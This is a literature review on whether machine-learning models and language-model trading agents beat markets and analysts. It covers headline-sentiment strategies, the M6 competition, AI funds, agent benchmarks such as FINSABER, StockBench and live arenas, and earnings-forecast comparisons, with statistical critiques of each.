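A newer model gives some support to the optimists. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (November 2026) reports Sharpe ratios for 1987–2016 of 1.50 with value weights and 1.98 with equal weights, even without microcaps. It compares these with 1.35 and 1.68 for Gu and colleagues' network on all shares. But Gu and colleagues' working paper gives 2.45 for the equal-weighted portfolio, so the newer model's lead there depends on which version of their results is used. The two studies also differ in inputs and portfolio construction, so the newer paper presents the comparison as a benchmark, not a controlled test.

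Return predictors also tend to weaken after publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that earlier papers had found to predict share returns. Portfolios built on these variables earned 26% less between the end of the original paper's data and its publication, and 58% less after publication. The 26% is an upper limit on how much of the original return came from chance patterns, and the further decline suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them. If the neural network's portfolio lost 58% of its return and kept the same volatility, its Sharpe ratio would fall from 1.35 to about 0.57 before trading costs.

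Decay also points to a subtle look-ahead bias. Gu and colleagues' model was not trained on future returns, but its 1987 forecasts already used characteristics that researchers identified later. Momentum, for example, became a well-known predictor only after a 1993 paper. *Real Time ML* (2024) avoids this bias by having a tree-based model search more than 18,000 signals instead of using ones chosen with hindsight. On data from 1963 to 2019, the resulting strategies still made money, but much less than the earlier ones. The newer strategies' returns are probably the fairest estimate of what an investor with the same software could have earned at the time.

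### Language models as readers of headlines

Company characteristics leave out most of what the news contains. For *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, revised October 2025) collected 159,137 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 US companies. They asked a version of GPT-4 with a stated training cutoff of September 2021 whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored good news as 1, bad news as −1 and "unknown" as 0.

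One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana and would buy back its own shares. A commercial sentiment tool scored this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

Each day, the researchers bought shares with good overnight headlines and sold short those with bad ones. From the previous close to the opening, this portfolio would have made money on 93% of days, but nobody could have earned that return because the news came out after the close. The 93% is also a share of days, which are easier to get right than single headlines because each day's return averages over many shares. Investors could trade from the opening to the close, when the portfolio gained an average of 0.34% a day and made money on 58% of days. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 2.97 before costs, and about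 three quarters of the gain came from the short positions.

The commercial sentiment score added nothing to GPT-4's score in predicting these later moves. Lopez-Lira and Tang also tested a more demanding baseline, a simple statistical model trained on past returns using OpenAI's numerical representations of the headlines. It reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.53. With less than three years of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.6, so GPT-4's advantage on overnight news could easily be luck.

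Trading costs remove much of the profit. The portfolio replaced about 190% of its value every day, counting both sides. At a cost of 0.10% for each purchase and later sale, the Sharpe ratio fell to 1.29, and at 0.20% the strategy lost money. Trading a quarter as fast raised the ratio only to 1.34 at the lower cost. The effect was also strongest in small companies, whose shares cost more to trade. For them, a good score rather than a bad one went with a next-day return about 1 percentage point higher, compared with 0.17 points for the rest. In the largest third of companies, prices didn't drift after bad news.

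The results also weakened over time:

| Period | Annual Sharpe ratio before costs | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think that investors' growing use of language models made prices react faster. The timing fits, but the periods are short, and the fall in returns from the first to the last is only about two standard errors. Leakage could also produce high returns just after the stated training cutoff, if the model's training data included information from late 2021. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue against this because GPT-4 did better relative to GPT-3.5 later in the sample, while leaked information should help most at the start.

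If the portfolio was as volatile as before, the 2024 ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a return of roughly 0.14% a day, less than the 0.19% a day that trading would cost at 0.10% per round trip. Wang's 2026 results suggest that the easy profit has also gone for large companies, where even low costs wiped out the headline signal's gains.

Some researchers use language models on slower signals, where trading costs matter less. In one strategy described by Alpha Architect, a model reads news about shares that have risen strongly over the past year and decides how much of each to hold. The strategy's Sharpe ratio from October 2019 to March 2025 was 0.69, against 0.57 without the model. But the researchers had tried 512 combinations of settings on the data up to December 2023, so only the last 15 months were a real test, and that is too short to establish a gain of 0.12. They also assumed a trading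 cost of only 0.02%, according to CXO Advisory.

Language models also appear to contain predictive information that isn't in any single headline. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) treats 12 versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of everything public at each model's cutoff. The information in the models was associated with later company results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures explained. This method can make use of the models' memory, which is a problem in other tests, because each model contains only information from before its cutoff. For the market as a whole, *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports that ChatGPT found predictive information in news about events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Look-ahead bias may explain part of this result, because the pandemic began before ChatGPT's release.

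### The M6 competition

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a live test, unlike those above. From March 2022 to early 2023, teams competed for $300,000 in prizes, making forecasts every four weeks for 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100, from lowest to highest. They also submitted a portfolio, which could include short positions.

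The forecasting score takes running totals of the probabilities from the lowest fifth upwards, does the same for the outcome, and averages the squared differences. Predicting a fifth next to the correct one therefore gives a better score than predicting one further away. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the forecasting baseline, which gives each fifth a probability of 20%, scores 0.16 on average. The investment score was the portfolio's return divided by its daily volatility, and the investment baseline put equal amounts into all 100 assets.

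Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 23.3% beat the forecasting baseline and 28.8% beat the investment baseline. The share that beat both was 6.7%, as expected if the two results were unrelated. Among teams with original forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04. The 15 teams with the best investment results did not put more money into the assets they forecast most accurately.

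One reason may be that a team could forecast well without knowing what would go up. A volatile share is more likely than a steady bond fund to end up in either the highest or the lowest fifth, so a team that gives volatile shares higher probabilities of both extremes will tend to beat the flat 20%. Knowing which assets are volatile helps an investor manage risk, but it isn't enough to decide whether to buy. This explanation would also fit the small, steady forecasting gains. Three teams beat the baseline in all 12 months, yet among the teams that beat both baselines, no forecast was more than 2.2% more accurate.

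The investment results were much less consistent. No team beat the equal-amounts portfolio every month. Makridakis and colleagues regard scores above 6.4, which 16 teams achieved, as a notable improvement on the baseline's 0.45. But dividing a score by the square root of the number of trading days, about 240, gives its *t* statistic, which is 0.4 for a score of 6.4. A team would have needed a score of about 31 to reach a *t* of 2. The spread of scores across teams was no wider than independent portfolios with no skill would produce in a year.

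The averages of the teams' entries did better than most individual teams. The average of all original forecasts beat the baseline. The average of the portfolios beat its baseline only after the organisers removed the worst fifth of teams, which nobody could have identified in advance.

Makridakis and colleagues also concluded that data-driven methods did better than pure judgment, but their figures are mixed. The 14 entries that used pure judgment had worse investment scores than the 171 data-driven ones, but a slightly better average forecasting score (0.175 against 0.182). Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted something new every month, and 39 never updated their first submission. M6 therefore gives little evidence of what a firm with a full-time staff could do.

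### Funds that say AI picks their shares

Funds with real investors pay every cost, and nobody can rerun their past with better settings. The best-known one that uses AI is the AI Powered Equity ETF, which began trading in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to choose US shares. From its launch to the end of 2024, it returned far less than a fund tracking the S&P 500, while charging 0.75% a year. If its returns relative to the market were as noisy as those of Wang's agents, we could estimate its alpha from seven years of data only to within about 5 percentage points a year. Even with that uncertainty, its record makes a large edge unlikely.

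An index of hedge funds that use AI in their trading, compiled by the data firm Eurekahedge, trailed the S&P 500 in the dozen years after 2009. Some of that gap arises because hedge funds usually take less market risk than an index fund. But funds choose whether to report their returns, and those that do badly tend to stop, which inflates the index's returns.

Human investment records show how much results can depend on the test period. Makridakis and colleagues point out that Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had a compound annual return about 16 percentage points higher than the S&P 500's from 1965 to the end of 2002, but that there was no significant difference from 2003 to 2022. An average over all those years would show a large lead, even though Berkshire's outperformance ended two decades earlier.

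The evidence is more favourable for firms whose managers use language models but still make the decisions themselves. *Generative AI and Asset Management* infers which firms do this by checking whether their trades follow signals that ChatGPT extracts from company conference calls. Adoption was low until 2021, jumped in 2022 and kept growing. Hedge funds that adopted earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't. But a fund's trades can match those signals even if it doesn't use ChatGPT, and firms that adopt new tools early may differ in other ways, such as the people they hire.

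## Testing language-model agents that pick stocks and trade

When a language-model agent places the trades itself, researchers can measure its returns directly, without having to infer from a fund's holdings whether AI was involved. Many published agents have beaten the market, but most of those results cover only a few months and a handful of shares. Longer tests, and tests that separate stock picking from simply holding shares, have given much weaker results.

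### Favourable backtests and their reruns

The agent in *FinMem* (2023) trades one company's shares at a time and keeps past news and events in a layered memory, where some kinds of information last longer than others. In its designers' backtest on five companies, it outperformed other language-model agents and trading programs trained on nearly a decade of data. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran it on four of those companies over the original test period, 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. They also ran ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a price from its past values.

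| Return over six months | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% | 7.6% |
| FinMem, as published | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% | 12.0% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| ARIMA | 15.0% | 23.8% | −4.8% | 44.8% | 19.7% |

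The last column shows the return an investor would have earned by giving each program the same sum for each company. FinMem's published lead over buying and holding is 24 points. In the reruns, it leads by about 4 points with GPT-4o-mini and trails by 4 points with GPT-4o. ARIMA, which can't use news, beats both versions. The test period falls before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model's training data may even have included information about that period.

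Some of the published lead probably comes from how FinMem's designers chose its settings. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers set the agent's attitude to risk by picking the setting with the highest return in the test period itself. Another agent, FinCon, traded only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so the choice of companies depended partly on news published during the test period.

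Xu, Wang and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of this kind. None fully documented when each input became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the shares, what trading cost, or how they settled on the final version. Of the ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The sample was hand-picked and the reviewers judged only what the papers document, so the review can't show how much the returns were inflated. In one rerun they cite, TradingAgents, a system in which several agents play the roles in a trading firm, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them, on five shares over a year.

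### Two decades and a hundred companies

Li, Kim and colleagues next extended the four-company test to cover 2004 to the start of 2024, or as much of that period as each company's history allowed. FinMem still beat buying and holding on Tesla, returning 42% a year against 38%, but did worse on Netflix, returning 13% against 24%. A second agent, FinAgent, which adds tools and chart reading, roughly matched buying and holding on both.

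Anyone choosing Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft in 2023 already knew that those shares had done well. The full version of the test, FINSABER, therefore draws on the companies that were in the S&P 500 during the period being tested, including those that later left the stock market. A simple rule picks a few shares for each period, and every program trades each share separately. The table gives annual returns averaged over shares and periods, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

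| Shares chosen | Buy and hold | ARIMA | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random (91 companies in all) | 6.7% (0.32) | 6.9% (0.26) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Recent winners (84 companies in all) | 9.9% (0.38) | 13.3% (0.54) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

Buying and holding significantly outperformed both agents in paired tests. The comparison is partly unfair to the agents, because one that sometimes holds cash will usually trail a fully invested account when shares rise over the long run, however well it picks stocks. Alpha adjusts for this, and neither agent's alpha differed significantly from zero. The largest was 6.6% a year, for FinAgent on recent winners (p = 0.35). That p-value implies a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about −7% to +20%.

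Both agents ran on models from GPT-4o's generation, which newer models have since overtaken. FINSABER is therefore strong evidence that the leads published in 2023 and 2024 depended on which shares and months were tested, but weaker evidence about agents built today.

### StockBench and JPMorgan's simulation

StockBench avoids the memory problem by testing models only on months after their training cutoffs. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index over 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. The baseline put equal amounts into all 20 and returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models beat it, with returns from 1.1% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 2.5% (a reasoning version of Qwen3), although the paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to do so. GPT-5 returned 0.3%.

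Trading costs, which StockBench leaves out, could erase the best agent's 2.1-point lead over the baseline. An agent that replaced a quarter of its portfolio each day at 0.05% a trade would have paid about 2.1% over the 82 trading days (2 × 0.25 × 0.05% × 82). Returns also vary considerably by chance from run to run. Three runs of Kimi-K2 had an average return of 1.9% and a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. When Chen and colleagues moved the test to January–April 2025, a falling market, every agent trailed the baseline. In May–August, a rising market, every agent beat it, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Portfolios that were more exposed to the market than the baseline would show the same pattern.

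Removing the news lowered Kimi-K2's return from 1.9% to 1.4%, and removing company data as well lowered it to 0.6%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that both inputs help, but the first drop is about a third of the standard deviation between runs.

JPMorgan simulated the eight agents that shift a portfolio's allocation as market conditions change. The best of them beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year. Suppose each agent's annual return typically differed from the 60/40 portfolio's by 2 points in either direction by chance. Even after ten simulated years, the standard error of each agent's average annual lead would be 0.63 points, and the best of eight independent agents without skill would be expected to lead by about 0.9. A real edge of 0.7 points would be valuable to a pension fund, but the best of eight simulated results can't establish that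 the edge is real.

### Live arenas

In a live test, the model cannot have seen the outcome in advance, but the live tests so far have been very short. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days. Nobody can rerun it for a later model, and the same is true of Agent Market Arena, which also streams live prices and news to its agents. In *LiveMACE* (2026), five models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro traded 17 US shares and six cryptocurrencies with simulated money for about 30 days. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is above 2 after 50 days and about 3.5 after 30, so these rankings contain almost no information about skill.

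Longer leaderboards have a similar problem. In *AStockArena* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 led with a return of 10.84% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.79. Its cumulative and annualized returns imply that the test lasted about four months, and that Sharpe ratio over four months gives a *t*-statistic of about 1. The best of ten agents with no skill would reach about 1.5 on average. GPT-5.1 made no trades and still finished above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost money.

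Readers also need to check that the language model made the trades. The paper-trading account in *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) followed the system's fixed fallback rules, so its return doesn't measure the model's decisions. It gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But it also fell 26.8% from its peak at one point, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and had a lower Sharpe ratio.

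Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, tested more capable models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran 200 accounts, each with $100,000 in simulated money, from 1 to 9 October 2026 (seven trading days), and told each agent to beat the S&P 500 fund. The agents worked in groups of ten. Members of some groups had no contact with each other, while members of others shared message boards or notes.

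Together the accounts gained 0.62%, while the fund gained 1.86%. Only 35 of the 200 accounts beat the fund. The average account still trailed by 1.23 percentage points after Fayaz and colleagues allowed for how much of its money was invested, so holding cash doesn't explain the shortfall. The accounts made $125,000 on the index fund and $122,000 on energy shares, but lost $112,000 on semiconductor shares and $12,000 on everything else, for a total profit of about $124,000. The agents' own picks therefore lost about $1,000 overall. GPT-6.1 Sol's accounts trailed by the least, mainly because they kept 82% of their money in the index fund.

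The 200 accounts were not 200 independent tests, because many of them made the same bets. All 50 Opus accounts bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day, including those in the groups without contact. Scaled down to seven days, the typical standard error for one run in Wang's benchmark is about 1.2 points. The shortfall is one standard error if the shared bets made the accounts behave like a single run, and about 14 if the accounts were independent. One week of trading isn't enough to show where the true figure lies between those extremes. Contact increased the overlap in two of the four model families. DeepSeek agents without contact held 14% of their portfolios in common outside the index fund, while those in contact held 30–40%. An investor who runs several agents to spread risk may get much less diversification than expected.

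The longest live record comes from a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets. In the first, 3,505 agents built on one Qwen model traded their owners' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. They could buy 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests mostly on popularity. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise nearly 5% before a purchase and sale broke even. With costs that high, most losses are weak evidence about the agents' forecasting ability.

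From June to August 2026, the second fleet traded leveraged cryptocurrency contracts, in which a position is larger than the money behind it. Most of these accounts held simulated money. Over four days in August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Only 15% of the agents active that week made money overall, compared with 53% of the traders.

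The gap in win rates is less certain than it looks. If the 353 trades were independent, the 41% win rate would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and the gap would be more than three standard errors. But trades opened on the same day depend on the same market moves, and Barton and colleagues found that intervals that ignore this were about 2.5 times too narrow. Widening the standard error by that factor reduces the gap to about 1.4 standard errors. The ordinary traders also came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful accounts.

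Over the longer record, from 8 June to 26 July, the second fleet lost $217,000 after fees and would have lost $148,000 without them. Its simulator left out slippage (the price change while an order goes through) and the regular payments that holders of these contracts make, so real results would probably have been worse. Barton and colleagues sorted the agents by trading style, prompt and starting date, and found no profitable group once they allowed for trades on the same day tending to gain or lose together.

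### Chinese shares with the names hidden

The tests above mostly report how much an agent made, but *From Knowing to Doing* also estimates where the return came from. Ten models traded the 300 companies in China's CSI 300 index over 548 trading days, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Because the period overlaps the models' training data, the researchers replaced company names and dates with codes. To check that the codes hid the companies' identities, they asked ten models to identify the shares from the same data, and the best model was right at most 3% of the time. The agents saw only prices and trading volumes, with no news or company accounts.

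A daily regression across all the shares then split each agent's return into a part common to all shares (close to the market's return), a part from styles such as momentum and volatility, and a part from stock selection.

| Model | Headline return | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
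| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The index returned 36.9%. Five of the ten agents beat it, three of them by more than 24 points, but all of that outperformance came from market and style exposure. Every agent's selection figure was negative except Claude Opus 4.7's, which was practically zero. The market, style and selection figures don't add up to the headline return, partly because the headline is the median of several runs while the other figures are averages over runs. For GPT-5.5 they add up to 36.9%, against a headline return of 61.3%, which suggests that its runs varied a lot.

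The paper gives no standard errors for selection. If these agents' picks were as noisy as those in Wang's benchmark, the standard error over the whole period would be about 11 points. With an error that large, the results of the six models from Qwen3.6-Plus to Step-3.5-Flash are compatible with no skill in either direction, while the last four models picked shares that did much worse than their styles would predict. Those four also had the highest turnover, at 73 to 101 a year, compared with 14 to 44 for the rest. At the simulator's charges, trading 100 times the portfolio's value in a year costs about 10%.

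As a tougher baseline, the researchers trained 18 ordinary machine-learning models on nine price-based signals, using pre-2024 data. The best returned 86.6% with a largest fall of 7.4%, while the best language model returned 85.3% with a largest fall of 24.5%. Picking the best of 18 after seeing the results overstates the machine-learning models' performance. Several of the others also beat the index, but a plain linear model did not.

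### Ninety-one runs in three US markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, separates skill from luck better than the other tests here because it covers three markets, repeats the runs and scores individual decisions as well as returns. It tests six small or mid-sized models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows average returns in the runs where Wang hid company names and dates.

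| | Jan–Nov 2026 (rising) | 2022 (falling) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
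| Equal amounts in all 56 shares | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |

All six models lost less than the index in 2022 because they held less in shares. On an average day the agents had between 44% and 57% of their money invested, depending on the period. Their timing was poor in 2020. Between the February peak and the March low they cut their shareholdings from 69% of their money to 14%, and by the end of June, when prices had recovered most of the loss, they had raised them to only 42%.

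The trend-following rule buys and sells when moving averages of the price cross. It beat every model in 2026 and 2020, but in 2022 it lost more than five of the six models did. It was the best of five textbook rules that Wang tried. The five averaged 4.1%, −10.0% and 25.4% in the three periods, so someone picking one at random would not have expected to beat the agents in 2026 or 2022. In FINSABER, trend following made only 2.5% a year on randomly chosen shares, while buying and holding them made 6.7%. The agents' failure to beat the rule shows that their returns were unremarkable, but it isn't a good reason to adopt the rule.

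No run had a significant alpha, and the largest *t*-statistic in absolute value was 1.79. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the combined size of the return's components. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year across all 91 runs, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Wang then scored the individual decisions. For each one, he swapped the share for a random share from the same sector on the same day, repeated this 1,000 times, and ranked the agent's actual result against the random ones. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the runs averaged 54. If the runs were independent, that would be a little over one standard error from 50. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance would put four or five at each end. The shares the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days (*t* = 2.2), so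 the sales were slightly counterproductive.

The five models that traded regularly were all more likely to buy shares with positive news, but the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' return relative to the index. To test whether news helped, Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without headlines, and again with each company's headlines replaced by another company's. Returns were 0.3 points lower than in the normal runs without headlines (95% interval for the change, −3.4 to 2.7) and 2.2 points lower with the wrong ones (−5.3 to 1.1). Each comparison used 18 pairs of runs, too few to rule out that real headlines add 2 or 3 points to the return over a period. The only measurable difference was in the worst week, when agents without headlines lost 0.8 points more.

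Timing errors can make news look valuable in other backtests. Wang sorted headlines into 22 combinations of event type and direction, such as good earnings news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, five combinations appeared to predict the next day's return. None did when he used the publication time and bought at the next market open.

Memory made little difference to the picks. Across the 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent saw real names, the runs with real names returned just 1.3 points more and had more market exposure.

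### What the null results rule out

A single run in Wang's benchmark would need an alpha of about 14% a year to be statistically significant, so the lack of significant runs rules out very little on its own. The average over all runs is much more informative. It suggests that these six models as a group, with this prompt and public information about the largest US companies, are unlikely to have a positive alpha worth paying for.

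This result doesn't rule out skill in one of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6's alphas in the three periods were 1.8%, −0.5% and 3.6%, which average 1.6%. Each run has a standard error of 7.2%, so the true average could be anywhere from about −7% to +10%. Wang's agents also had no tools, long memory or private data, and the benchmark doesn't cover small companies.

There is little evidence on whether stronger models do better. The Chinese test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are more capable than most of Wang's models, and showed no meaningful gain from stock selection. Fayaz and colleagues tested even newer models, but only for seven days. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with Claude Fable 5 and two cheaper Qwen models, and scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best available one. The average shortfalls were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis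 points, with no significant difference between the models. When asked again, Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models changed theirs in 90–95%, but Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run.

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models in December 2026. Those models could have a large edge, though nothing in these tests suggests that more capable models pick better shares.

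### Following instructions

The agents were much better at following instructions than at finding profitable trades. In Wang's main study, 4,390 of 4,394 decision steps produced a usable reply, and all four failures came from Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Wang also added rules to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt and compared each new prompt with the original on the same market, in six pairs of runs using nine shares and index funds.

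| Rule added to the prompt | Change in share of money invested | Change in largest fall from a peak | Change in return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 30% in cash when markets look uncertain | −30.3 points | −9.4 points | −5.6 (−19.4 to 4.5) |
| Always keep 30% in cash | −36.7 points | −12.7 points | −4.2 (−18.7 to 7.6) |
| Always keep 50% in cash | −49.6 points | −18.4 points | +0.1 (−19.5 to 16.8) |
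| Sell any share that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 points | −5.0 points | −4.9 (−16.1 to 6.3) |

Each of the three cash rules reduced the amount invested in all six pairs, which made the portfolio safer, as holding more cash would in any account. The two fixed cash rules gained 12 and 24 points in 2022 but lost 21 and 25 points in 2020. No rule improved the choice of shares. In a separate study, Wang gave three models accounts that let them borrow to hold positions worth up to twice their money, and none of them borrowed.

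Barton and colleagues found the same pattern with real users. When an owner's instructions named a level of leverage, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). Without a specific instruction, the agents' median leverage stayed at five times in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, while forced closures of losing positions rose from 0.7% of trades to 4.3%. Prompts that made agents calculate how far the price could fall before a forced closure did not change the size of their positions.

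Agents also sometimes kept following instructions that no longer applied. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and cited that strategy three weeks later.

Controls outside the model worked better. Barton and colleagues recalculated 6,400 past trades as if an automatic order had closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result improved by 39 basis points a trade, mostly because the order prevented the largest losses. The best of the 16 exit rules they tried still lost 9.5 basis points a trade.

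## Testing earnings forecasts against human analysts

An earnings forecaster gets hundreds of results every quarter, so it can show skill much sooner than a trading agent can. The analysts' consensus forecast also provides a precise benchmark. But the consensus is wrong in predictable ways, and a program can exploit those errors without knowing anything about the companies.

### How good the analysts are

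From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, researchers often compared analysts with statistical rules that extend past earnings, and they mostly concluded that the analysts were more accurate. Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), however, compared analysts with the random-walk forecast, which repeats last year's earnings per share, for US companies between 1983 and 2008. According to the summary in *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), they found that this rule was more accurate than analysts over longer horizons and for smaller or younger companies. A program that beats analysts two years ahead, or on companies that few analysts follow, may therefore still be no better than repeating last year's figure.

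Optimism explains part of the analysts' weakness at long horizons. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) compared analysts' forecasts with reported earnings for US companies from 1986 to 2019. One quarter ahead, analysts forecast 31.9 cents a share on average, and companies reported 29.1 cents. Two years ahead, the averages were $1.77 and $1.39, so the forecasts were 28% too high.

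Some analysts might still be much better than others, in which case a program should have to beat the best of them. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) tests for such differences using about 460,000 forecasts of annual earnings by 2,810 analysts, for companies that at least ten analysts followed between 2012 and 2019. The researchers shuffled the forecasts at random among the analysts and compared the resulting spread of accuracy with the real one. The two were nearly the same, and the most accurate real analysts did slightly worse than the most accurate ones in the shuffled data. An analyst with an outstanding record in this sample was probably lucky, so the consensus forecast is a fairer benchmark than the previous year's most accurate analyst.

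### Why most companies beat the consensus

Companies in the S&P 500 usually report more than analysts expect. FactSet (2026), a data firm that compiles consensus estimates, found that 78% of them beat the earnings consensus over the past five years, and that the index's companies together earned 7.0% more than estimated. Over the past ten years, the figures were 76% and 7.4%. In the second quarter of 2026, 87% beat the consensus on earnings and 77% on revenue, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026).

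The third quarter had nearly as many beats, but they were smaller. When over 88% of companies had reported, 84% of them had beaten earnings estimates (MarketWatch, *Profit surprises are normalizing*, 2026). Combined earnings were only 2.7% above the estimates, the narrowest margin in about four years (MarketWatch, *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations*, 2026).

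Analysts can be too optimistic on average even though most companies beat their forecasts, partly because analysts lower those forecasts as the report approaches. Butters (2025), in *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates Slightly for S&P 500 Companies for Q4*, notes that they usually cut their estimates during the first two months of a quarter. Roberts (2026), in *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates*, describes investor-relations teams that encourage this by steering analysts towards targets the company can exceed. A consensus that started too high is therefore often slightly too low by the time the company reports.

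Another reason is that counting beats is different from averaging errors. Suppose eight of ten companies report earnings 2 cents above the consensus, and the other two report earnings 30 cents below it. Then 80% of companies beat the consensus, but the average result is 4.4 cents below it. A few big misses can outweigh many small beats, particularly among the smaller and younger companies that van Binsbergen and colleagues' sample includes. In the S&P 500, combined earnings also tend to exceed the estimates, so the consensus there is usually too low by either measure.

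For these ten companies, the choice of error measure also changes which rule looks better. A rule that adds 1 cent to every consensus forecast is closer than the consensus to the actual result for eight companies. But it misses the other two by 31 cents instead of 30, which raises the mean squared error from 183 to 193 and gives it a skill score of −5%. A rule that subtracts 4.4 cents is further from the result for the same eight companies, yet its skill score is +11% because it reduces the two large misses.

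| Rule | Companies where it is closer than the consensus | Mean squared error (cents²) | Skill score | Mean absolute error (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | – | 183 | 0% | 7.6 |
| Consensus plus 1 cent | 8 of 10 | 193 | −5% | 7.0 |
| Consensus minus 4.4 cents | 2 of 10 | 164 | +11% | 10.2 |

None of these rules uses information about a particular company. A program that wins against the consensus more often than it loses, or has a smaller squared error, may have learned only the usual size and direction of the analysts' errors. That can still be useful, but it is very easy to copy.

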